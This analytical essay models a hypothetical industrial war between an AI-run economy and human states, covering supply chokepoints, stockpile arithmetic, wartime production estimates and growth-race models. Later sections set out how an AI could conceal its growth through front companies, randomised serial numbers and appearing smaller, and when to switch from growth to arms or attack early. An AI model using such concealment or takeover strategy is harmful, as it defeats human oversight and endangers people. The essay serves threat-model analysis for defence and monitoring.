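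Even TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker, needs years to add new supply. It began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there around the end of 2024. A newcomer without access to ASML's chipmaking machines would first have to copy them.

An AI could instead make do with the chips it already had. The central estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which is very uncertain, is that a server with eight AI chips matches about 30 human brains. At that rate, a million such chips could control 3.75 million robots running nonstop, which could do the work of about 16 million people. Binder notes that an AI built for a single task can need much less computing than a brain, so routine jobs might need few advanced chips. Many more factories make the simpler chips that control motors.

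### Rare-earth magnets

Robots, drones and missiles use rare-earth magnets to keep their electric motors small and strong. Global Rift's *Why the West Can't Quit China's Rare Earths* (2026) cites International Energy Agency estimates that China mines about 60 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets, refines 91 per cent and makes 94 per cent of the strongest type of magnet. Western governments have committed billions of dollars to alternatives since April 2025, but all the supply that companies plan outside China would meet well under a fifth of world demand in 2035.

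In April 2025 China began requiring exporters to get a licence for each sale of any of seven rare earths, including two that magnets need to work at high temperatures. Within weeks some foreign factories ran short of parts. Ford closed its Chicago car plant for a week in May, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift model in Japan. In *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality*, Kim, Dhir and colleagues at the IEA treat the controls as proof that the danger of relying on one supplier is no longer theoretical.

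In October 2025 China announced rules that would also cover foreign products containing as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese rare earths. Baskaran (2025) warned in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* that the rules endangered American arms and chip production. China suspended them after a summit with the United States. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, ahead of another expected meeting between the two presidents (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). The April licences remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

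China has since used the controls to restrict sales to particular countries rather than to cut off all exports. It exported a record quantity of magnets in the first half of 2026, but held back sales to the United States and, from January, restricted those to Japan, according to Hsiao's *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (2026). Buyers also paid more. ChinaTechNews' *China Fires Up Advanced Magnet Fortress as Pentagon Ban Looms* (2026) reports that China's revenue from rare-earth exports rose 53.5 per cent in the first eight months of the year. The known damage to foreign factories is therefore short stoppages and higher costs, but nobody has yet seen the effects of a complete embargo.

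An AI without these magnets could use induction motors, which get their magnetism from current in metal windings. They are heavier for the same power, which matters much more in a robot's wrist than in a conveyor belt. The AI also wouldn't need a large magnet industry at first. ChinaTechNews describes one new Chinese factory that can make 5,000 tonnes of magnetic material a year. If a humanoid contained 3 kilograms of magnets, that factory could supply about 1.7 million robots a year, provided it could get refined rare earths. If China sided with the AI, the human states would face the shortage instead.

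### Transformers, fuel and grid power

Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between power stations, long-distance lines and factories, are a weaker chokepoint. Relatively few companies make them, and buyers already wait years for delivery. In the United States, a single company makes the special steel for their cores. But transformers are an old technology that requires skilled metalwork rather than secret methods, and a new factory takes a few years at most to build. In the meantime, an AI could link several smaller transformers, reuse large ones from closed plants, or generate power beside its factories. A shortage would hurt most in the first few years, when electricity is already the slowest industry to expand.

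Energy passes the first test completely. Binder allows about 1 kilowatt for each robot and 12 for each server, so the million chips and 3.75 million robots in the example above would need a little over 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The factories would need additional power. Many countries sell fuel, so it would be hard to cut off the fuel supply of an AI with open trade routes. But a single plant often depends on one local grid, whose operators can disconnect it in seconds.

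Solar panels and batteries would remove this dependence, though the AI would grow more slowly. China makes most of the world's panels, but a panel works for decades once installed. People's control over energy is therefore greatest at the start of a conflict and shrinks as the AI builds its own supply.

### How long a stockpile would last

An AI that expected a blockade could stockpile supplies, but fast growth would use them up quickly because each new factory would need the same input as the old ones.

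Suppose an industry uses *u* tonnes of a material a year when deliveries stop, and its use doubles every *T* years. After *t* years, it will have used

*u* × (*T* / ln 2) × (2^(*t*/*T*) − 1)

tonnes in total. If its stock equals *S* years of use at the initial rate, the stock runs out when this total reaches *S* × *u*. Solving for *t* gives

*t* = *T* × log₂(1 + *S* × ln 2 / *T*)

With ten years' supply and a doubling time of one year, *t* is log₂(7.93), or about three years.

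| Stock, in years of initial use | Lasts, if use doubles every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 years | 0.8 years | 0.9 years |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 30 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 7.0 |

Doubling a large stock of a material makes it last longer only by about the time the industry takes to double. Using less of the material also adds little time. If the AI used a tenth as much per factory, a stock equal to ten years of current use would become equal to a hundred, but as the industry grew, it would run out in about six years instead of three.

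Three years might still be enough, because by then the industry would be eight times its original size. If the missing input were durable, like chips, the industry could keep running after the stock was gone and could turn to making weapons.

### Olson's argument for substitutes

The economist Mancur Olson doubted that any single good was essential to a war economy, as Harrison explains in a VoxEU column. Olson thought planners confused a good with its uses. A rich country uses wheat, oil or copper for many purposes, some vital and some trivial, so when supplies shrink it can give up the trivial ones. It can also switch to other materials and assign workers to replacing what it has lost.

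Britain's food supply was Olson's main example. Before the Second World War, Britain imported nearly two thirds of the calories its people ate. German submarines helped halve food imports by 1942, yet the average person ate about as many calories as before. Farmers grew more, and the government never had to ration bread or potatoes during the war.

Olson also criticised the use of Leontief's input-output tables to choose bombing targets. The tables assume a fixed recipe for each product, so removing any ingredient appears to stop production entirely. Binder's basic calculation makes the same assumption, so using it to estimate the effect of a blockade would exaggerate the damage.

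But Olson accepted that substitution has limits. It works best when the economy is rich, with many trivial uses to give up, and the enemy cuts off only part of the supply. An AI-run industry built for maximum growth might have few luxuries to sacrifice, and the largest use it could give up would be building new plants. It could divert those materials to keep its existing plants running, but then it would stop growing, which is what its opponents would want.

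### The American rubber shortage

Early in 1942, Japan overran the plantations of Southeast Asia, and the United States lost 97 per cent of its natural rubber supply, according to *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026). About 70 per cent of rubber went into tyres, for which there was no satisfactory substitute. A year's output from the remaining producers, in Africa and Latin America, would have covered two weeks of American use. Guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber, took four years to mature.

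American officials had foreseen the danger, but Jesse Jones, who controlled much of the government's lending, refused to pay high prices for a larger rubber stockpile. In February 1941 he also cancelled a plan for synthetic rubber plants that he considered wasteful. His office argued that the existing stock would last three years. But the stock peaked in April 1942 at 634,000 long tons, less than ten months' supply at the 1941 rate of consumption.

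The government then raised planned synthetic rubber capacity from 40,000 tons a year in May 1941 to 805,000 by the middle of 1942, according to Hucks (1947), an official of the rubber programme. At Institute, West Virginia, nearly 7,000 people worked around the clock at the peak of construction, and rubber-making units started seven months after builders broke ground.

The main synthetic rubber combined three parts of butadiene, a gas, with one part of styrene. Companies already sold styrene, but butadiene was difficult to get because it had no other commercial use, so there was no existing output to divert. Standard Oil wanted to make it from petroleum by an untested process, and the government built most of its programme around that plan. The government later added plants that made butadiene from alcohol. These were simpler and needed fewer scarce pumps and valves. The first butadiene plant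 opened only in April 1943. By June 1944 the alcohol plants had made three quarters of all the butadiene, while the three largest petroleum plants had only started up that year.

Until the plants were running, the country had to save rubber. Conant, Compton and Baruch (1942), in *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee*, calculated that essential needs to the end of 1943 would exceed stocks and imports by 211,000 tons, even if private cars got no new tyres. They recommended a speed limit of 35 miles an hour, which would make tyres last nearly 40 per cent longer. They also called for nationwide petrol rationing, although most places had plenty of petrol, because people who drove less would wear out fewer tyres.

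Americans used half as much rubber in 1942 as in 1941. Output of the main synthetic rubber rose from under 4,000 tons in 1942 to about 180,000 in 1943 and 670,000 in 1944. Total rubber use in 1944 recovered to 91 per cent of its 1941 level.

Field objects to the usual description of the synthetic rubber programme as a miracle, though it appears to support Olson's argument strongly. Manufacturers had to blend the synthetic with natural rubber in almost every product, and aeroplane tyres could contain no synthetic. Blends also took up to a third more labour to process. By the end of 1944 the natural stock had fallen below 94,000 tons, and officials forecast that an invasion of Japan would exhaust it in 1946. The 51 plants cost about $700 million to build and $2 million a day to run. Field estimates that buying and storing an equal amount of natural rubber before the war would have cost $780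 million, a little over a third of the programme's total cost.

Field goes further and argues that the shortage made an invasion of France in 1943 nearly impossible. This claim is harder to establish because it assumes that an invasion would have required as much extra rubber as the whole increase in American use between 1943 and 1944. The evidence for a damaging two-year delay is much stronger. An AI-run industry that doubled every year would need a stockpile of more than four times its initial annual use to keep growing through such a delay.

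### Ball bearings and fuel in Germany

About half of Germany's ball bearings came from plants around Schweinfurt. American bombers badly damaged them in August 1943, and by September output had fallen to 35 per cent of its earlier level. A second large raid followed in October, but German defences shot down 62 of the 228 bombers, and the Americans did not return for four months.

German engineers used that time to redesign equipment to take other kinds of bearings, draw on stocks and spread production over more sites. Machine tools had survived much better than the buildings around them. The official American inquiry into the bombing, reprinted in *Strategic Bombing Surveys*, found no evidence that the attacks had measurably affected essential war production. This is a good example of substitution, but the pause makes it a weak test of what sustained attacks could have done.

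The attack on fuel was sustained. Germany had very little natural oil, and by 1944 it made all its aviation petrol in a few synthetic plants. Bombers began hitting the plants in May, and monthly output of aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. As many as 350,000 people worked on repairs and new underground sites. They often had a plant partly running within days, but the bombers came back. The largest plant, Leuna, was attacked 22 times over a year and averaged 9 per cent of its capacity.

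After Allied bombing cut output at Germany's synthetic fuel plants, the country's fuel stocks lasted about six months. The air force cut pilot training, and in early 1945 Soviet troops overran 1,200 German tanks that had no petrol. The plants also made nitrogen for explosives, so factories had to fill some shells partly with rock salt.

Fuel differed from bearings in ways that would matter for an AI. Synthetic fuel was already Germany's substitute for oil, and little of it went to uses the country could give up. The plants were also too large and complex to split into small workshops, as chip factories are today. Most importantly, the Allies could bomb them again each time the Germans made repairs. A human coalition that stopped selling chips but could not reach the AI's own plants would give it time to recover, as the pause in bombing did for Schweinfurt.

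### Russian gas

The loss of Russian gas in Germany was a more recent test of economists' predictions. Russia supplied 55 per cent of Germany's gas in 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues estimated that losing Russian energy would cost Germany between 0.5 and 3 per cent of GDP. Marginal Revolution's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023) recounts that the German chancellor called such modelling irresponsible and warned that whole branches of industry would have to close.

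Russia stopped most gas deliveries that summer. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, found that Germany got through by importing gas from other countries and using about a fifth less. The economy had a mild recession. Moll and Schularick had helped to write the original estimate, so they were evaluating their own work, but the GDP figures clearly contradict the predictions of collapse. *How Germany Made It Through Winter Without Russian Gas* (ECONtribute, 2023) reports their conclusion that Germany could also have coped with a cut-off in April 2022. That is less certain, because the economy would have had less time to prepare.

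Moll and colleagues think the episode holds lessons for a future break with China over Taiwan. The comparison is weaker for an AI at war with people in general. Germany could buy gas from Norway and liquefied gas on the world market, but an AI would have no other seller if every human supplier refused.

### Who would have to cut off the supply?

Suppliers would first have to recognise the danger. Jones had years of warnings about rubber and still put off spending the money. An AI buying chips and transformers for profitable factories might look like any other good customer, and refusing its orders would mean giving up income because of a threat that many people doubted.

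Governments would also have to agree to a blockade. This is easier for chips than for fuel, because a few governments could stop ASML and TSMC from selling, while dozens of countries export oil, gas or coal. But when there are fewer suppliers, a blockade depends more on each of them, and a blockade of magnets would be impossible without China.

Sanctions are difficult to enforce even when governments agree on them. Chinese drone parts reach Ukraine through Poland, and an AI could use front companies in the same way. According to VoxEU, most sanctions imposed since 1945 to change a state's behaviour seem to have failed.

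A blockade would also hurt the countries that imposed it. Germany kept buying Russian gas for months after the invasion of Ukraine because its government feared the economic damage from stopping. Moll and colleagues call the failure to act sooner a missed opportunity. The damage would be much greater for a country whose factories and power stations relied on the AI to run them.

Cutting off supplies could also start the war it was meant to prevent. American oil sanctions in 1941 helped push Japan to attack Pearl Harbor while it still had fuel. An AI that saw its stocks running down would have a similar reason to attack early, or to seize the plants that made what it lacked.

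## How well can one side estimate the other's production?

Before refusing to sell chips or transformers to an AI, human states would want to know how large its industry was. Governments estimating a rival's production have sometimes been wrong by a factor of five or more. In August 1942, British and American intelligence agencies thought Germany was building 1,550 tanks a month, but German records show it was building 342. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how a small team in London later came much closer by studying serial numbers.

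### Counting tanks from serial numbers

Suppose a country numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and its enemy captures five, numbered 17, 68, 94, 145 and 210. The country has built at least 210 tanks, and probably more, because the enemy is unlikely to have captured the very last one. The gaps between the captured numbers can be used to estimate how many more. The other 205 of the first 210 tanks fall into five gaps, one before each captured tank, so the average gap is 41. If the gap after tank 210 is about as long, the total is about 210 + 41, or 251.

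In general, if the enemy captures *k* tanks and the largest number is *m*, the average gap is (*m* − *k*)/*k*, so the estimate is

*m* + (*m* − *k*)/*k* = *m* + *m*/*k* − 1

Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, derive this formula from probabilities. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. There are C(*N*, *k*) possible sets of *k* captured tanks. If the largest number is *m*, the other *k* − 1 tanks must come from the *m* − 1 below it, so the probability of that result is

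C(*m* − 1, *k* − 1) / C(*N*, *k*)

Multiplying each possible *m* by its probability and adding the results gives the average largest number, *k*(*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1). Setting the observed *m* equal to this average and solving for *N* gives the same formula as before. The other serial numbers don't improve the estimate because, as *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026) notes, *m* and *k* contain all the sample's information about *N*.

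Five captured tanks give only a rough estimate. About one time in 20, all five would come from the lowest 55 per cent of the series, so the true total could plausibly be as high as 382. If 20 captured tanks had the same largest serial number, that upper limit would be about 244.

The estimate also changes if the starting number is unknown. Clark and colleagues show that the best guess is then *s* × (1 + 2/(*k* − 1)) − 1, where *s* is the difference between the largest and smallest numbers observed. For the five tanks above, this gives about 288 instead of 251.

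### How well it worked

The London team belonged to the Economic Warfare Division of the American embassy and began work in early 1943. It started with tyres, because the British had already recorded the markings on about 2,000 from crashed aircraft and captured supply dumps. Each tyre had a serial number and a two-letter code for its date. Some makers had based the code for the month on a word or name, such as their own, which made it easy to break. The team estimated that Germany made 175,500 tyres a month in early 1943, which was within 6 per cent of the official German average for that year. Other Allied agencies had put output at between 900,000 and 1.2 million a month.

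The team collected about 1,200 tank chassis numbers, many from captured log books and repair records. Ruggles and Brodie compare the results with the accepted intelligence of August 1942 and with German records.

| Tanks built in the month | Actual output, from German records | Estimate from serial numbers | Conventional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
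| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the conventional agencies, because their figures date from August 1942, while the London team was looking back from 1943 or later with more evidence. But the extra time alone is unlikely to explain errors this large. The agencies had extrapolated from pre-war data using British and American experience, or worked out how many tanks the German army would need. Their secret reports contradicted one another so much that an analyst could find support for any figure, and analysts tended to choose one that seemed reasonable.

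The formula assumes consecutive numbering and random capture, and the German data did not fully meet either condition. Each new tank model started at a fresh block of 100 chassis numbers, which left the end of the previous block unused. The team noticed that only 10 to 20 per cent of the chassis numbers it had collected fell in the last quarter of a block, and corrected for the gaps. It later switched to gearboxes, whose numbers ran in one or two unbroken series for each type of tank. Aircraft tyres made up almost 60 per cent of the tyre sample but only 15 per cent of production, because so many had come from planes shot down over England, so the team analysed them separately.

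Even a few tanks could be enough to estimate production. Shortly before the Normandy landings, the Allies had only two Panthers to examine, each with 48 rubber-tyred wheels. Every tyre bore the number of the mould that had shaped it. The older tank's tyres all came from nine moulds at one plant, while the newer tank's came from three companies, one of which had about 80 moulds. British manufacturers advised on how many tyres a mould could make, and the Allies calculated that Germany was building 270 Panthers a month in February 1944. The actual number was 276, which was more than the Allied armies had expected.

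The method failed badly for flying bombs. The team estimated from serial numbers on parts that Germany had made 18,000 of the bombs in June and July 1944. The Germans had probably finished no more than 6,000, because they lacked sheet metal for final assembly. A rival could overestimate an AI-run industry's output in the same way if that industry ran short of a chokepoint input, since its other factories might go on making parts for some time.

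### The bomber gap

In 1954 American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 heavy jet bombers by mid-1959. They had little evidence, because Soviet secrecy meant that parades and air displays were among the few chances to see new weapons. At one display in 1955, the Soviet air force apparently flew the same ten Bison jet bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations, which made it look as if there were at least 20. Since some aircraft are always out of service, analysts concluded that there might be 40 in all.

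The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* reprints the official estimate from March 1956, which put the Soviet force at about 40 Bison and 35 Bear heavy bombers and projected 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. The Soviet Union eventually built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service as bombers.

The projection was industrially plausible. Going from 75 bombers to 700 in three and a half years means doubling every 13 months, and American output of heavy bombers had grown far faster in the Second World War. The projection was wrong about what Soviet leaders wanted. They were unhappy with the Bison and, by the late 1950s, had decided to concentrate on missiles. The estimate had warned that they might do so and had described its numbers as uncertain.

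The first good evidence came from the U-2, an American spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. In July 1956 U-2s photographed nine long-range bomber bases, and the pictures showed no Bisons at any of them, although the US Air Force believed there were almost 100. The White House then refused the Air Force's requests for more bombers. But the flights were secret, so when the CIA lowered its figures that November, it could not explain why. Some members of Congress suspected the administration of understating the threat to save money.

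### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. The following table shows the alarming American projections that followed. The figures come mainly from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an internal review that a CIA official wrote in 1968.

| Date of estimate | Date it refers to | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
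|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 |

Even the last figure was somewhat high. According to a later estimate published by the State Department, the Soviet Union deployed its first intercontinental missile at four launchers in one complex.

U-2 flights could have settled the question sooner, but President Eisenhower feared provoking the Soviet Union and allowed none over its territory for 16 months before July 1959. The missile was so large that analysts thought it had to travel by rail, so pilots followed railway lines in search of launch sites. They found none away from the test range. The air force still insisted that 100 missiles might be in place, while the CIA, army and navy doubted there were any. Overflights ended in May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down a U-2. In *Penetrating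 the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird credit the U-2 and the Corona photographic satellites with the breakthrough. The intelligence agencies eventually concluded that the gap in missile programmes favoured the United States.

The Soviet missile force did grow fast, but later than expected and with better missiles. According to the CIA review, Soviet leaders chose in 1958 to deploy only a few of the first type while they developed the next. A later American estimate, also published by the State Department, put the force at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964, roughly ten times the September 1961 figure. A planner who discounted every warning because of the missile gap would probably have been wrong within three years.

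### Why these estimates were too high

The analysts often confused what the Soviet Union could build with what it was building. According to the CIA review, they had no direct evidence of missile production and assumed a large, steady build-up because Soviet industry seemed capable of it and the weapon seemed valuable. They also reasoned that a lack of evidence for missile sites did not mean there were no sites. That was fair while American cameras had covered only a small part of the country, but it meant that photographs showing no sites could hardly ever lower the estimate.

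Underestimating also seemed more dangerous than overestimating, because a few hundred missiles might have destroyed American bombers on their unprotected airfields. According to the review, the analysts would have preferred to give no figures, but defence planners needed them.

The armed services' estimates also matched their interests. For mid-1963, the Air Force, which operated America's bombers and long-range missiles, projected 700 Soviet launchers. The CIA projected 400, and the army and navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, projected 200. The heads of army and navy intelligence also recorded a dissent in a *National Intelligence Estimate* that the State Department has published. This doesn't prove that anyone was dishonest, since people can interpret ambiguous evidence to suit themselves without noticing. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, made matters worse by boasting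 to journalists in November 1959 that a single factory had produced 250 rockets in a year.

### Estimates that were too low

Intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival. According to David (2020), a curator at the Smithsonian's air and space museum, the United States failed to anticipate almost every important Soviet missile breakthrough up to 1957, including the first intercontinental tests and Sputnik. Those surprises help explain the inflated projections that followed.

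The London team seriously underestimated German production of assault guns, armoured vehicles on tank chassis that Germany built in large numbers. Its estimates missed 71 per cent of the 1942 output and 62 per cent of the 1943 output. Allied collectors were more interested in tanks, and the team had no serial numbers for many types of assault gun. A separate study of gun production had indicated the true level, but the team did not use it. Ruggles and Brodie found that serial numbers generally led to underestimates of German production, except for trucks and flying bombs.

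Whether analysts overestimate or underestimate a rival's production therefore depends partly on their method. They tend to overestimate it when they start from what the rival could make, and to underestimate it when they count only what they have seen.

### Old information about a fast-growing rival

Counting what one has seen becomes riskier when the rival is growing quickly, because the evidence is always somewhat out of date. If output doubles every *T* years and the latest information is *L* years old, actual output is

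2^(*L*/*T*)

times the figure in the report. With a doubling time of one year, a perfectly accurate count that is a year old understates current output by half.

| Age of information | Doubling every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times the reported output | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 16 | 4 | 2 |

If an industry's output has doubled every year for a long time, half of everything it has ever made is less than a year old. New weapons take time to reach the front, so captured weapons will include too few recent ones, and the tank formula will give the total for an earlier date. By the end of the war the London team had cut this delay considerably. It knew Panther production for November 1944 by January 1945, and its estimates for V-2 rockets were only about two weeks behind. Those delays would matter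 little even for an industry that doubled every six months.

Analysts could correct for delay by projecting the trend forward, but small errors in measuring growth soon become large ones. Suppose they estimate output at 100 one year and 200 the next, and each figure could be off by 20 per cent. The true growth multiple could then be as low as 160/120, or 1.3, or as high as 240/80, or 3. Projecting from 200 for two more years gives about 360 at the lower multiple and 1,800 at the higher. Analysts with the same data could reasonably disagree about whether the rival was a nuisance or an emergency. A government that believed the higher figure might attack early.

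### What an AI-run industry could hide

An industry large enough to fight a war would be hard to conceal because it needs so much power. Almost all the electricity that factories and data centres use ends up as heat, which has to escape even from an underground site. The million AI chips and 3.75 million robots in the earlier example would need a little over 5 gigawatts, not counting the factories. At an average of 10 watts per square metre of land, solar farms would need 500 square kilometres to supply 5 gigawatts. After the industry had doubled five times, they would cover more land than Northern Ireland. Fossil-fuel and nuclear plants need much less space, but they produce hot exhaust or warm cooling water, and most fossil-fuel plants need constant fuel deliveries.

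Outsiders can already estimate the power capacity of the largest AI data centres. Epoch AI does this from satellite images, partly by examining the cooling equipment outside the buildings.

Freight would be another clue. Tesla's Shanghai factory turns out more than 4,000 tons of cars a day, and at least that weight of parts and materials has to arrive. Open-pit mines are visible from space, and so are the roads, railways and ports that serve them. The U-2 pilots searched along railway lines because large sites needed freight.

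Production inside the buildings is much harder to see. A satellite image can show that a plant is large and busy without showing whether it makes tractors or armoured vehicles, and finished weapons can sit in ordinary warehouses. Small products are the hardest to count. Ukrainians assembled drones in home workshops that Russia struggled to find and bomb, and an AI could spread out its final assembly similarly. Heat and power use would not reveal how efficient the factories were either. If an AI learned to make twice as many robots from the same electricity, it would look no more productive than before.

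An AI's industrial growth would also be hardest to notice early on, when it would be easiest to stop. If the AI had 1 per cent of world industry and doubled it in a year, total world output would rise by only about 1 per cent, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. After five doublings, its industry would be almost a third the size of today's world industry, which would be impossible to miss.

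During that early period, the main difficulty might be telling which factories the AI owned or ran. If it bought them through front companies or managed them for human owners, they would look ordinary in satellite images. Company records, electricity bills and suppliers' sales would be more useful. For example, as long as people made all the advanced chips, sales records could set an upper limit on how many the AI had, not counting smuggled chips.

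Khrushchev and other Soviet leaders exaggerated their strength to deter an attack. An AI that needed a few quiet years might instead want to seem smaller and slower than it was. People might also depend on AI systems to interpret the images. Human experts took until the end of August 1956 to finish their first evaluation of that summer's U-2 photographs. AI could do such work much faster, but governments would have to be sure that the AI they used was not helping their rival.

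### Would serial numbers still help?

One side probably could not estimate the other's production very well. Germany numbered its tanks in order because this made it easier to manage spare parts and trace faults. An AI could give each machine a random number and keep the true order in a database, at almost no cost. Its enemies would then learn nothing from the formula used to estimate German tank production from serial numbers.

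Physical traces would be harder to remove. Moulds and cutting tools can leave small flaws on everything they shape, so analysts could match parts from the same mould without serial numbers. Suppose one batch of captured parts comes from 20 different moulds and a second batch comes from another random 20, with four moulds appearing in both. A fifth of the moulds in the second batch were also in the first, which suggests that the first batch contained about a fifth of all the moulds, so there are about 100. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking some animals and seeing how many they catch again. An AI could defeat the method by printing parts individually or finishing their surfaces, but that would slow production.

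More fundamentally, analysts need equipment to examine. The Allies had tanks and tyres to study because they were already fighting Germany. If an AI built up its industry for years before any fighting, analysts would have no captured weapons to study, though people might buy or inspect its civilian robots.

### The AI's view of human production

An AI could probably estimate human production more accurately than people could estimate the AI's. Governments publish industrial statistics and procurement contracts, and listed companies publish accounts. An AI that managed stock, scheduled deliveries or ran machines for human firms might also have hourly data on their output.

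An AI with access to individual plants' records could add up their output itself, and might even know more than the governments concerned. The highest count of Ukraine's drone output in 2023 is almost twice the official one, partly because the two cover different things. Ruggles and Brodie found that the German armaments ministry's figures for flying bombs contradicted reports from the assembly plants so badly that no accurate total exists.

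States could take sensitive factories off shared networks, go back to paper records and stop publishing figures, but this would make it harder for allies to coordinate. An AI might still be able to infer a good deal about non-military production from purchases of steel, electricity and parts. Future decisions would be harder to predict. American analysts in 1956 misjudged what Soviet leaders would choose to build, and even with every factory's order book, an AI could similarly misjudge how many civilian plants frightened governments would convert to arms.

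## When does compounding growth overtake a bounded surge?

If each side knew exactly what the other was producing, who was ahead would depend on how high people's output could climb, how much industry the AI started with, and how fast that industry doubled. The model below combines these three factors using deliberately simple assumptions. It is an original illustration, not a published forecast.

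### The basic race

People's yearly arms output follows an S-curve towards their surge ceiling, *H*:

people's output = *H* / (1 + *c* × e^(−*βt*))

Here *t* is the number of years since mobilisation began, *β* sets how quickly output approaches the ceiling, and *c* sets where it starts. If *c* is 19, output starts at 5 per cent of the ceiling. Harrison's curve for American war production has a *β* of about 1.8. With these two values, output reaches 24 per cent of the ceiling after one year, 66 per cent after two and 92 per cent after three.

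The AI's output starts at *A* and doubles every *T* years, so after *t* years it is *A* × 2^(*t*/*T*). Once people are at the ceiling, the two sides are equal when *A* × 2^(*t*/*T*) = *H*. Solving for *t* gives

crossover time = *T* × log₂(*H*/*A*)

The logarithm is the number of doublings the AI needs. At a starting capacity of 1 per cent, *H*/*A* is 100, so the AI needs 6.6 doublings. The table gives the crossover time in years.

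| Starting capacity | Doubling every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years | Accumulated output, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.0 | 10.0 | 19.9 | 13.2 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 6.6 | 13.3 | 9.3 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The last column shows when the AI's total output since the start equals people's, assuming people produce at their ceiling from the first day. If they instead climb from 5 per cent, they lose about 1.7 years of full output, but the 9.3-year figure falls only to 9.0.

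The climb matters much more when the AI starts large. With a starting capacity of 10 per cent and a one-year doubling time, the AI would begin with twice people's output. People would pass it after about nine months, and the AI would retake the lead after three and a quarter years. An AI that started at 50 per cent would never fall behind. Against an AI that started at 1 per cent, people's lead would grow from fivefold to about sixteenfold over two years, then shrink.

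Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes a similar calculation for a company with a monopoly on the best AI. If the company owned $1 trillion of factories and equipment and had nine months to overtake the $400 trillion that everyone else owned, its capital would have to double every month. If its capital doubled every year, it would need more than eight and a half years. Tom Davidson, who wrote it, would bet against monthly doubling soon after machines match human abilities. He later thought monthly doubling more plausible for an AI that had first greatly improved its own software.

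### A slow first doubling

In the formula, every doubling takes the same time. In Binder's model of the transition from today's economy, electricity output took about four years to double and another two to double again. If the AI's industry followed that pattern before doubling every year, an AI that started at 1 per cent would cross over after 10.6 years instead of 6.6. The delay adds the same four years for any AI that needs at least two doublings, so it makes the largest proportional difference to those that start with the most industry. For an AI that starts at 10 per cent, the crossover time more than doubles, from 3.3 years to 7.3.

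How the AI got its industry determines whether the full delay applies. An AI that took over a whole national economy would inherit its shortage of machine tools. An AI that bought plants one at a time could have chosen toolmakers, steelworks and power stations, so it would have less to correct.

### Growing or arming

The crossover times above compare the AI's entire output with people's arms output. They show when the AI could make more weapons than people do if it stopped building factories. Until then, it has to choose between weapons and growth.

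Soviet planners faced a similar choice between machinery and consumer goods in the 1920s, and the economist Grigory Fel'dman built a model of it. *Simple Equations of the Fel’dman Model* explains that investing more in plants that make capital goods leaves less for plants that make final goods. Output of final goods eventually becomes higher anyway, because the capital-goods industry grows faster. The main question for a production race is how long that takes.

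For weapons, the wait has a neat answer if the AI knows when the war will start. Suppose that is *D* years away. The AI reinvests everything for *s* years and then makes nothing but weapons. Its arsenal at the start of the war, measured in the same units as output, is

*A* × 2^(*s*/*T*) × (*D* − *s*)

Waiting slightly longer to switch raises weapons output at a rate of ln 2/*T* but shortens the time left to produce them at a rate of 1/(*D* − *s*). The arsenal is largest when the two rates are equal, which happens when

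*D* − *s* = *T* / ln 2

or about 1.44 doubling times before the war. With a one-year doubling time, the AI should switch about 17 months before the fighting starts, however large its industry is and however distant the war.

An AI that arms from the beginning does much worse than one that grows first. The next table compares the two. The first puts half its output into weapons throughout, so by Binder's estimate it doubles every 20 months. The second doubles every year, then switches to weapons at the best moment. Both start at 1 per cent, and people always produce at their ceiling.

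| | Grow first, then switch | Half to weapons throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons made in 8 years, in multiples of the AI's first-year output | 136 | 32 |
| People's total over the same 8 years | 800 | 800 |
| Years until the AI's arsenal could equal people's | 11 | 17.5 |

The comparison favors early arming, because an AI that doubles its industry every 20 months while reinvesting half its output would double it in about ten months by reinvesting everything, rather than the year assumed. Even so, the AI that armed throughout would need 12.7 years to match people's yearly arms output. The 11 years in the table is longer than the earlier figure of 9.3 years, which counted the AI's factories as weapons.

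An AI that put growth before weapons would be almost unarmed for years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two countries of equal size whose economies could each grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year. After two years, a country that reinvested everything would have about twice the production of a country that reinvested half. If the slower country had spent the other half on weapons, the faster country could match its arsenal in about five months by switching all its production to weapons. But it would first have to survive two years without weapons while the slower country was armed.

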